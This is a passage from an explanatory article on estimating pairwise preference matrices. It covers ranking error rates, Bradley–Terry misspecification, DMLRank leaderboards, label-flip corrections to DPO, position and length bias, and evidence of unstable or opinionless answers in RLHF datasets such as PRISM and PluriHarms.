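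If users compare only some of the pairs, the error is roughly 1 divided by the average number of comparisons per option. Shah and colleagues show that under the weaker conditions of weak or moderate transitivity, the guaranteed error is almost as bad as with no assumption at all. Weak transitivity helps so little because any table whose entries above the diagonal are all at least one half satisfies it, so knowing one entry barely helps to estimate another.

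### The cost of computing the best estimate

The method that achieves 1/n finds the strongly transitive matrix closest to Y. The simplest way to do this is to try every order of the options, but ten options have 3.6 million orders and twenty have over two billion billion. Shah and colleagues suspect that no method can compute this estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

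Shah and colleagues therefore also analyse a fast alternative, singular value thresholding. It breaks Y into a sum of patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, and measures the strength of each pattern. Pure noise rarely produces a pattern stronger than about 2√n, so the method subtracts 2.1√n from every strength and drops the patterns that fall below zero. Its error shrinks only as 1/√n, and they prove that no other threshold improves this rate.

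Later work has narrowed the gap. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) gave polynomial-time methods with a faster rate, but Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, describe the gap as only partly closed. The last column below shows the typical error per entry for 10,000 options, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Assumption and method | Average squared error | Typical error |
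|---|---|---|
| One score per option, maximum likelihood | 1/n | 0.01 |
| Strong transitivity, best possible method | 1/n | 0.01 |
| Strong transitivity, singular value thresholding | 1/√n | 0.1 |

Nobody has proved that the remaining gap is unavoidable. Researchers had conjectured that a similar gap was unavoidable when ranking experts by their answers to a set of questions, where a better expert is at least as likely to be right on every question. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) disproved this by giving a fast method with the best possible rate. That method finds the order of the experts, which Carpentier and Verzelen note is easier than estimating all the probabilities.

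### When many options are equally good

These rates describe the hardest matrices, and many real ones should be easier to estimate. Some car buyers, for example, don't care which of several expensive cars they are offered. *Feeling the Bern* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) calls a group of interchangeable options an indifference set. Its members beat one another half the time and do equally well against every other option. If the largest set has k members, the best achievable average error is about (n − k + 1)/n², up to logarithmic factors. With 90 interchangeable options out of 100, that is about a ninth of the error when no two options are interchangeable. The number and sizes of the smaller sets don't affect this rate.

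An estimator that picks the closest transitive matrix does not get this benefit. Suppose 100 options are all equally good and each meets the other 99 once. By luck, the most successful will win about 62 times and the least successful about 37 times. A method that fits the best order will treat this luck as a real ranking. *Feeling the Bern* proves that, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, this estimator adapts to easy tables no better than one that ignores the data and puts 0.5 in every cell.

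A modified version that rewards large indifference sets comes close to the best achievable error, but there is no known way to compute it quickly. The paper's fast alternative first orders the options by their number of wins. It then finds the largest group whose win counts are all within √n ln n of one another and shuffles that group at random, which discards differences that could be due to chance. Finally, it finds the transitive matrix closest to the data under the resulting order.

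On the hardest tables, this method has the same 1/√n error rate as singular value thresholding, but its error falls as the largest indifference set grows. Its error can be about √n times the best achievable error. Every polynomial-time method has a gap of that size on some kinds of table if, as a standard conjecture holds, it is computationally hard to find a small hidden group of mutually linked points in a random network. The guarantee means little in practice for tables of ordinary size, because it includes a factor of (ln n)⁸, which is about 50 million for 10,000 options.

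### When a narrow model is worth its errors

A narrow model such as Bradley–Terry has less variance than a flexible one because it has fewer parameters to estimate. But when its assumption fails, its estimates converge to the wrong values as the data grow. In the earlier table, the probabilities are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry estimates approach 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82. These match each option's total wins, but each estimate is off by about 0.08.

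The fit can still be the better choice when data are scarce. By a rough calculation, its average squared error in this example is smaller than that of the win fractions up to about ten comparisons per pair. With more comparisons, the win fractions are more accurate, and their error keeps shrinking while the fit's levels off.

Shah and colleagues prove that for some strongly transitive matrices, every model with one score per option leaves an error that does not shrink as the number of options, n, grows. They also simulated matrices in which the higher-ranked option won 90% of the time, however far apart the two options were ranked. On these matrices, the error of Thurstone's model, fitted by maximum likelihood, stayed constant as n grew, while the error of singular value thresholding shrank at about the rate 1/√n. Thurstone's model did better on matrices generated from the model itself, where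 its error shrank at the faster rate of 1/n.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training finds the Bradley–Terry matrix closest to the true one, even when the model is misspecified. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here means the extra penalty per answer from predicting with the fitted probability instead of the true one. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the closest matrix depends on which pairs people see.

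### Leaderboards without a fixed formula

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMLRank, a method for ranking language models that does not require the Bradley–Terry formula to hold. DMLRank lets the preference matrix differ from prompt to prompt. It first uses a general-purpose prediction model (a set of decision trees in the paper's experiments) to estimate the probability of each outcome for each pair of language models on each prompt. It then turns each prompt's matrix into one score per language model and averages the scores over prompts.

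The analyst can use Borda scores, the Bradley–Terry scores that come closest to the table's log-odds, or Rank Centrality. Rank Centrality scores each language model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend on it if they kept switching between models and tended to move to the ones that win.

Any error in the predictions would carry over into these scores, so DMLRank adds a correction based on the recorded answers. It takes the difference between each answer and its prediction, divides it by the probability that the data would include an answer for that pair and prompt, and multiplies it by how strongly the score depends on that entry. Suppose the predictions for a pair average 0.7, but users chose the first language model in 60% of a random sample of comparisons. The differences average −0.1, and the correction lowers the estimate to 0.6. Each prediction comes from a model trained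 on other prompts, so it cannot simply copy the recorded answer.

Frauen and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. With 1,000 prompts, it reduced the average error of the Borda scores from 0.38 to 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores in 17% of runs without the correction and in 94% with it. For Bradley–Terry scores, the corrected intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing the true scores in 85% to 90% of runs, depending on the number of prompts.

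Another simulation varied how far the data departed from the Bradley–Terry model. A version of the estimator that assumes this model had the smallest error when the data followed it, but the version without that assumption did better when the data didn't.

The researchers also derived a rule for choosing which comparisons to pay for. It favours pairs whose answers vary most and that most affect the scores. With the same budget, its error was 8% lower than random selection's for Borda scores and 4% lower for Bradley–Terry scores, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

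Frauen and colleagues then applied DMLRank to public Arena data with 32,980 prompts and 20 language models. The rankings largely agreed with an earlier published one, though the Bradley–Terry scores differed from it more than the other two kinds did. Since nobody knows the true ranking, this shows only that the method gives plausible results on real votes. DMLRank's scores are also less stable when users rarely see some pairs, because dividing by a very small probability allows a few answers to change a score greatly. The method also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a pair gets an answer does not depend on what that answer would be. If visitors tend to leave without voting when both responses are bad, the correction cannot remove the resulting bias.

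## How mistaken labels distort the probabilities

Suppose users choose A over B two times in three. Under Bradley–Terry, the remaining third are real preferences for B on those occasions, not mistakes. In a recording mistake, the user preferred A but the record shows B, perhaps because the user clicked the wrong button or mixed up the two responses.

Under Bradley–Terry, choices of B become rarer as A's score rises further above B's, and eventually almost disappear. But someone who clicks the wrong button one time in ten will keep doing so however good A is, so the recorded share for A levels off at 90%.

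### A fixed flip rate

The simplest model of mistakes gives every recorded answer the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being the opposite of what the user meant. There are two ways for i to be recorded as beating j. Either the user meant i and the record is right, which has probability (1−ε)P(i,j), or the user meant j and the record is wrong, which has probability ε(1−P(i,j)). The recorded probability Q is the sum:

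Q(i,j) = ε + (1−2ε)P(i,j).

Careless clicking fits this formula too. A user who clicks at random in a fifth of comparisons has a flip rate of 0.1, because half of the random clicks happen to be right.

With ε = 0.1, the table with strengths 4, 2 and 1 becomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.74 |
| **B** | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.633 |
| **C** | 0.26 | 0.367 | 0.5 |

Every entry has moved a fifth of the way towards one half, since Q − ½ = (1−2ε)(P − ½). If ε is below one half, this shrinkage cannot change which of two entries is larger or move an entry across one half. The Condorcet winner and the order of the Borda scores therefore stay the same, although the scores themselves change from 0.733, 0.5 and 0.267 to 0.687, 0.5 and 0.313.

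The log-odds, however, no longer add up. They are now 0.547 for A over B and 0.547 for B over C, for a total of 1.093, but 1.046 for A over C. From the first two entries, Bradley–Terry would predict a probability of 0.749 for A over C, and the table has 0.74. Detecting such a small difference would take about 9,000 comparisons of A and C. The discrepancy is much larger when preferences are strong. If A, B and C have strengths of 100, 10 and 1, the same flip rate lowers the probability from 0.909 to 0.827 for A over B and for B over C, and from 0.990 to 0.892 for A over C. Adding the log-odds would predict 0.958 for A over C.

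Flips also make data less informative. When the true probability is near one half, a flip rate of ε multiplies its distance from one half by 1−2ε but leaves the random variation almost unchanged, so the number of answers needed to detect the difference rises by a factor of about 1/(1−2ε)². For example, telling a true probability of 0.55 from 0.5, with a 95% margin equal to the gap, takes about 384 answers without flips and 600 at a flip rate of 0.1, which is 1.56 times as many. The factor is 4 at a flip rate of 0.25 and 25 at 0.4.

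### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a way to train on flipped answers as if they had not been flipped. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by dividing the model's current probability of writing it by its probability before this training, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. The penalty for each comparison is the usual −ln P(chosen, rejected).

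The conservative loss, a simple existing remedy, adds 1−ε times the penalty for the recorded answer to ε times the penalty for the opposite answer. Mistaken labels have already moved the recorded probabilities towards one half, and this loss moves the model's predictions further in the same direction. If the true probability is 0.8 and 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), the recorded probability is 0.74, and the prediction that minimises the conservative loss is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.692.

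The corrected loss subtracts where the conservative loss adds, and then rescales:

corrected loss = [(1−ε) × (penalty for the recorded answer) − ε × (penalty for the opposite answer)] / (1−2ε).

To see that this is unbiased, let a be the penalty for the answer the user meant and b the penalty for the opposite answer. With probability 1−ε the record is right, and the corrected loss is [(1−ε)a − εb]/(1−2ε). With probability ε the record is wrong, and the loss is [(1−ε)b − εa]/(1−2ε). The average is

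[(1−ε)²a − ε(1−ε)b + ε(1−ε)b − ε²a] / (1−2ε).

The terms with b cancel, leaving a × [(1−ε)² − ε²]/(1−2ε). Since (1−ε)² − ε² equals 1−2ε, the average is exactly a. The corrected loss on flipped data therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the answers users meant.

For a score gap of 1.386, the ordinary penalty is 0.22 if the user chose the higher-scoring response and 1.61 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the corrected penalties are 0.05 and 1.78. If the user meant the higher-scoring response, the corrected penalty averages 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, which matches the ordinary penalty for that choice. The corrected penalties are further apart, so the loss varies more from one answer to the next, which is why the correction cannot recover the information that flips destroy. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean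 data, the same factor as for a single entry.

The proof does not depend on how a and b are calculated, so the correction also works for reward models and for penalties that do not come from Bradley–Terry.

In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a small language model, write film reviews from their opening words. They took each review's true score from a program that measures how positive a text is. They made 10,000 comparisons for training and flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, the reviews scored 0.88 on average with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.99 with the corrected loss. Ordinary DPO trained on unflipped comparisons also reached 0.99. The conditions were ideal for the correction because the flips were uniform and the researchers knew their rate.

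When each pair has only one answer, as in most data for training reward models, the corrected loss can make a flexible enough model ever more certain of every recorded answer, including the flipped ones. The ordinary loss also pushes the predicted probability of the recorded answer towards 1, but the push fades as the prediction gets there. With the corrected loss, a constant push of ε/(1−2ε) remains, and the loss falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1. The conservative loss stops pushing once the prediction reaches 1−ε.

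Another option is to account for flipped labels in the probability itself by minimising −ln[ε + (1−2ε)P(chosen, rejected)], where ε is the flip rate. With unlimited data, the true probability still minimises this loss, although Chowdhury and colleagues object that the loss is biased because its average does not equal the ordinary loss on clean data. The penalty for one answer never exceeds −ln ε, or 2.30 for a flip rate of 0.1.

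### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

With unlimited data, the corrected loss solves the flip equation backwards and estimates each entry as (Q − ε)/(1−2ε). If the true flip rate is 0.1, different assumed rates give these results:

| Assumed ε | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.648 | 0.767 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.9 |
| 0.26 | 0.778 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.833 | 1.1 |

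Guessing too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, and guessing too high a rate makes preferences look stronger than they are. Either way, the entries keep their order as long as the guess is below one half. A uniform flip rate cannot exceed the smallest entry in the recorded table, which is 0.26 here, so correcting with a rate of 0.3 produces an impossible probability. Any rate from 0 to 0.26 would fit this table.

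If we assume Bradley–Terry, only ε = 0.1 makes the corrected log-odds add up. But this inference can be wrong if the assumption is false. Suppose users never make mistakes and truly choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 75%. These probabilities do not fit Bradley–Terry, but they would fit it after a correction for a flip rate of about 0.24. The correction would raise 0.7 to 0.89 and 0.75 to 0.98, making fairly weak preferences look strong.

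As the flip rate nears one half, the correction becomes useless in practice. At 0.45 it divides by 0.1, which turns a margin of error of 0.05 into 0.5. At one half, every recorded entry is 0.5, whatever users prefer. Above one half, the recorded order is the reverse of the true one, and readers can't detect this from the table alone.

Chowdhury and colleagues did not know the flip rate for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and chose 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on part of the test data. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, is a weak guide to the flip rate because uniform flips change the size of preferences but not their direction. With this setting, the language model Llama-2-7B improved its win rate over its starting version by 51%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for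 the conservative loss. This result shows that the correction can help on real data, but not that one label in ten is wrong.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Mistakes are probably more common for some pairs than others. Two long technical answers are harder to compare than two short ones, and users may misread them more often. If every pair's flip rate is below one half, each entry stays on the correct side of one half even when the rates differ, but the overall ranking can still change.

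Suppose A's answers are so technical that users flip 40% of the comparisons involving A, but make no mistakes when comparing B with C. In the 4-2-1 example, A over B falls from 0.667 to 0.533 and A over C from 0.8 to 0.56, while B over C stays at 0.667. B now has a higher Borda score than A, 0.567 to 0.547. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by total wins, so it would also put B first, although A still beats both B and C in the recorded data.

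*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes flipping-aware DPO, which estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. The estimate depends on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and how far apart their current scores are. The method puts this rate inside the probability, as in the loss above, and alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. It ignores an answer if the pair's estimated flip rate is one half, and trains towards the opposite answer if the estimate is higher.

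To test it, the researchers flipped labels in two public data sets. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features of this kind, and flipped the pairs whose probability exceeded 0.8. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured its accuracy on test labels that they had not flipped:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
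|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 58.6% |
| Conservative loss | 67.2% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Corrected loss | 70.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 98.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss performed worse than the uncorrected one. The proof for the correction assumes that flips don't depend on the content of the pair, but in this test they did. Flipping-aware DPO's performance barely dropped on UltraFeedback. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, it reached 78.9% with 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

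These figures probably overstate how well the method would handle human mistakes. The researchers flipped the label on every pair above a threshold, which concentrated the mistakes in one recognisable kind of pair. They made the task somewhat harder by limiting the method to the length features, but length partly determined which pairs they flipped. The evidence from data without added flips is mixed. On UltraFeedback, the method's accuracy was almost five points higher than ordinary DPO's, but its responses won about as often (66.9% against 67.0%, with a language model as judge).

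If each pair may have its own flip rate, a single entry cannot determine both the rate and the preference. A recorded 0.74 could come from a true probability of 0.8 with 10% flips, a unanimous preference with 26% flips, or even a true probability of 0.2 with 90% flips. Separating these cases requires further assumptions, such as that flip rates depend in a simple way on length. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates of the flip rates converge quickly, but the proof assumes that the language model's scores give the correct preference probabilities.

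### Bias towards the first or longer answer

A flip rate below one half can reverse an entry only if mistakes are more likely in one direction than the other. Suppose B is longer than A, and 30% of the users who prefer A pick B because its length makes it look more thorough. Users who prefer B always pick B. In the 4-2-1 example, the recorded share for B is 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.533, so B appears to beat A. Collecting more answers would only make us more confident in the wrong order.

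We can model a bias towards the first answer by adding a bonus to the log-odds of whichever response users see first. With a bonus of 1, users choose A over B with probability 0.845 when A comes first and 0.424 when B comes first. If B always came first, the table would wrongly show B as the winner. If each comes first half the time, the average probability of choosing A is 0.634. Randomising the order therefore prevents the reversal but still shrinks the probability towards 0.5, here by about as much as a flip rate of 0.1 would.

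Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, address this problem in language models used as judges, which often break the complement rule. In the example above, each response would win more than half the time when shown first, and the two probabilities, 0.845 for A and 0.576 for B, add up to 1.42 instead of 1. The researchers query the judge in both orders and average the two estimates of the probability that i beats j, which restores the rule. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response is shown first, averaging the log-odds instead removes it and gives A a 0.667 probability of winning.

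Length is harder to deal with because users cannot see the same answer at two different lengths. An analyst can estimate the effect of length by including it in the model, but some users want longer answers because they contain more. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the table should include this effect as part of the preference or remove it as an error, and cannot decide this from the users' choices alone.

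### Users who differ in reliability

Some users make more mistakes than others. One way to model this is to give all users the same scores but each user a separate inverse temperature β. With the scores of A, B and C from before, an equal mixture of careful users with β = 2 and careless users with β = 0.5 gives 0.693 for A over B and 0.804 for A over C. Under Bradley–Terry, adding the log-odds of A over B and B over C would give 0.836 for A over C, so the averaged probabilities don't fit the model even though each user follows it exactly.

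A low β describes an annotator who struggles to tell similar options apart but gets easy comparisons right, whereas with a flip rate, mistakes are as common on easy comparisons as on hard ones. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, uses a flip rate and treats each annotator as a mixture of a skilled judge and one who answers at random.

Earlier, β could not be separated from the spread of the scores. When several users share the same scores, we can estimate their relative values of β by fixing a scale, for example by setting one user's β to 1. The fit then gives more weight to answers from users with a high β. Qian and colleagues' model, BT-σ, uses this approach to combine the judgments of several language models on summaries and other generated text. It divides the score differences by 1/β for each judge and learns these divisors together with the scores, without human labels. It ranked texts more accurately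 than simple averaging of the judges' probabilities. Judges with higher estimated reliability also tended to make choices that formed fewer cycles.

Reliability in this model means agreement with the shared scores. If three users rank the options A, B, C and a fourth always ranks them C, B, A, the fourth user is perfectly consistent, but the best-fitting β for that user is negative, or zero if the analyst does not allow negative values. At zero, the user's answers have no effect on the fitted scores. A model meant to discount careless users can therefore also discount consistent users with unusual tastes.

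### How much of the public data is mistaken?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to look for errors in five public data sets:

| Data set | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
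| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The researchers call these percentages estimated noise ratios. Cleanlab checks labels without human review, using a model that predicts each label after training on other examples. It flags a label when the model's confidence in a different one is high enough. The threshold depends on the model's average confidence in each kind of label.

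Such a program can flag a large share of correct labels. Suppose that in every pair, 61% of people prefer one response and 39% the other, that each pair has one recorded answer, and that nobody makes a mistake. The best possible model would always predict the majority's choice with 0.61 confidence. Its average confidence in the recorded labels would be 0.52, so the program would flag every minority answer, or 39% of the data, which is almost exactly the figure for HH-RLHF.

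The number of samples suggests another reason for the high figure. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 comparisons, so the 321,600 samples are probably individual responses, each labelled as chosen or rejected. Comparisons do not measure absolute quality, so the rejected one of two good responses may be better than the chosen one of two bad responses. A model that sees one response at a time would then disagree with both labels, even though both are right.

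Flagging is better at finding unusual labels than wrong ones, so a low percentage doesn't prove the labels are accurate either. A language model supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, and another model may find its judgements easy to predict even where people would disagree with them. If users consistently favour longer answers by mistake, the predicting model will learn to do the same and won't flag those mistakes.

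Pan and colleagues note that preference data are subjective and that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, but their proposed training method leaves out a share of the samples, mainly those whose labels conflict with the labels of similar texts. They tested it on the three data sets with the fewest flags, after adding artificial errors. On HelpSteer, it reduced the average squared error of the predicted ratings from 0.083 to 0.063. In that test they knew that many of the conflicting labels were wrong, because they had changed them. If the conflicts come from honest disagreement, leaving out those samples removes the minority's answers from the data. An entry of 0.61 would then become 1, and a divided group of users would look unanimous. To tell errors from disagreement, an analyst needs to know who gave each answer and whether they would give it again.

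## When people give unstable answers or have no preference

Some users have no opinion about the pair in front of them, and others form one only because someone asked. Their answers still produce entries in the matrix that look like any others. A flip rate does not describe these cases, because it assumes that every user had a preference to report and that the record of it is sometimes wrong.

### Answers without an opinion

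*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, summarises a 1964 study of political survey answers by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that, on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

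Suppose 100 users compare A with B. Forty prefer A, and the other 60 have no preference and pick at random. The matrix entry for A over B is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This probability can be stable, and more answers would estimate it more precisely. But the Bradley–Terry interpretation, that A's score is moderately higher than B's, fails here because a minority clearly prefers A and the majority has no preference.

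The same entry of 0.7 would arise if all 100 users preferred A and the flip rate were 0.3. Correcting for that rate turns 0.7 into 1, which is right if the users made mistakes. But if 60 of them had no opinion, the corrected entry wrongly counts them as preferring A.

### Preferences formed while answering

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking in mind before they are asked, and instead build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. Suppose a user picks A over B 90% of the time when thinking about accuracy and 60% of the time when thinking about tone. If each comes to mind equally often, the matrix entry is 0.75. If tone comes to mind nine times in ten, it is 0.63. The probability depends on the mix of circumstances, so an entry measured with one set of instructions may not hold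 under another.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an average such as 0.75 can describe a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object when answers vary with things a model should not learn, such as surface wording or presentation order. For instance, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

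Answers also depend on the method of asking. In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. This contradicts the assumption that one set of scores explains both choices and valuations. A matrix based on choices could rank A above B, while one based on prices ranked B above A.

Judgments of language models show a similar gap. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated each one from 0 to 100. A person's ranking and ratings agreed on the best model in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. If few ratings were tied, the two methods put about 79% of pairs in the same order. The disagreements could be mostly random error between close ratings, unlike the reversals between gambles, which ran in a predictable direction.

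A choice between two options can also depend on what else is available, which psychologists call a context effect. In the 4-2-1 example, users pick A twice as often as B whether or not C is on offer. Suppose instead that C is a slightly worse version of B, which makes B look good, and that users offered all three choose B 50% of the time, A 45% and C 5%. B now beats A when C is present, even though A still wins without C. This breaks Luce's choice axiom, so P(A,B) has no single value unless we specify the other options. Showing users only two responses at a time helps, but many data sets derive their pairs from larger groups.

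### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

One such data set is PRISM, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) had 1,500 people talk to language models and rate up to four responses to each opening prompt. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

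Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 240 of the 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Many of these differences are not inconsistencies. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the others, the person may have liked one response more.

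The PluriHarms figure has the same problem. It comes from seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these four pairs, both prompts ask for a description of children tormenting a cat, but one asks for a more graphic version. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences come from people who, as the researchers expected, rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

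The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, far above the overall 19.9%. An appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and the 56.4% figure seems to come from this larger set. That set may include many different responses to the same prompt, and we would expect someone with preferences to rate those differently.

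The remaining three PluriHarms pairs are better evidence, because the two versions in each pair make the same request in different words. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The average ratings of the two versions were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. Some people may have seen a real difference, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output.

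### Are the unstable answers non-attitudes?

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
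| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that repeats the prompt word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The classes depend on the researchers' judgment of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the non-attitude class because they could not think of a preference that would explain the ratings. They treat the strong link between content and class as support for their scheme, but they had assigned the classes partly by content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

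The 25 cases are 57% of the inconsistent ratings that the researchers selected, not of all ratings. The sample excluded people who rated a greeting the same way twice, although they may also have had no preference. The study therefore gives no estimate of how common non-attitudes are.

Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion, because the selection required identical text and the same model but not different dates. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses sampled from the same model, and for a simple greeting the two could easily be identical. Someone who rates identical sentences on one screen 50 and 100 has probably misunderstood the task or isn't reading. Kirk and colleagues also warn in their account of PRISM that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings.

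A person's ratings can change without changing which response they prefer. If someone rates response A at 87 and B at 40 on Monday, then A at 54 and B at 20 on Friday, they prefer A both times. But when the two ratings are close, a change of a few points can reverse the preference. We therefore cannot convert the PRISM results into an error rate for a preference matrix.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has more direct evidence. Participants compared two responses to their own questions, one written by a model with access to personal information about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be chance.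 Participants could also switch to "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.

Ignoring ties, we would see 68% agreement if users picked their preferred response 80% of the time in every comparison. We would also see it if they had fixed preferences in 36% of comparisons and picked at random in the other 64%. Every answer carries some information about a preference in the first case, but most carry none in the second.

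Instability also seems to depend on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses and gave highly consistent answers when asked again after a substantial delay, even with the responses in reverse order.

### Filtering out inconsistent users

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent users from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these users, they grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each user's ratings varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that user's ratings drawn at random, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

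This measure does not use repeated questions. A user who gives 20 to a mild prompt about animal cruelty and 90 to a graphic one will tend to have a higher ratio than a user who gives 90 to both, although the first user may be reading more carefully. The filter can therefore remove people who draw finer distinctions.

Filtering out users above the median ratio also removes people with different views. Those users gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than users below the median, so removing them will turn some verdicts from "not harmful" to "harmful", whether or not their opinions are genuine.

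The 18.6% is hard to trace. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five users. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels were drawn only from the consistent half of users instead of from all users, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the inconsistent half. A random half of the users would be a better baseline, since removing people at random would also change some close verdicts.

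The researchers' own analysis suggests that removing people is the wrong remedy. In their statistical model of the inconsistency ratio, users' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost nothing. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between users for about a ninth. If people are less consistent on some themes than others, it makes more sense to examine the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

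### Would better noise models or attention checks be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods can already handle unstable answers, for example by giving each user and each item its own parameters in a Bradley–Terry model. They agree that such models exist, but reply that each class of answer needs a different treatment. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, fix confusing interfaces, and keep genuine preferences. They add that inconsistent users in PluriHarms leaned towards lower harm ratings, whereas ordinary noise would scatter ratings evenly around a common value.

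The point about lower ratings is weak, because a model can give each user a separate average as well as a separate noise level. The need for different treatments is a better argument. A user who picks at random and a user who finds two responses equally good both choose each response with probability 0.5. A more complex noise model cannot distinguish them without other information, such as a "no opinion" answer.

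Another objection is that the users were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content. The PluriHarms results support this reply. Someone rating at random would contradict themselves as often on the Goldman Sachs questions as on the reactor requests, but large differences were almost five times as common on the reactor requests. Inattention is harder to rule out for the 25 non-attitudes in PRISM, because a person who isn't reading would also rate a greeting 10 one time and 100 another.

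Averaging over many answers does not remove the effect of wording, because that effect is a consistent bias, like the bias towards longer responses. Random picks, by contrast, only pull the entry towards one half, as uniform flips do.

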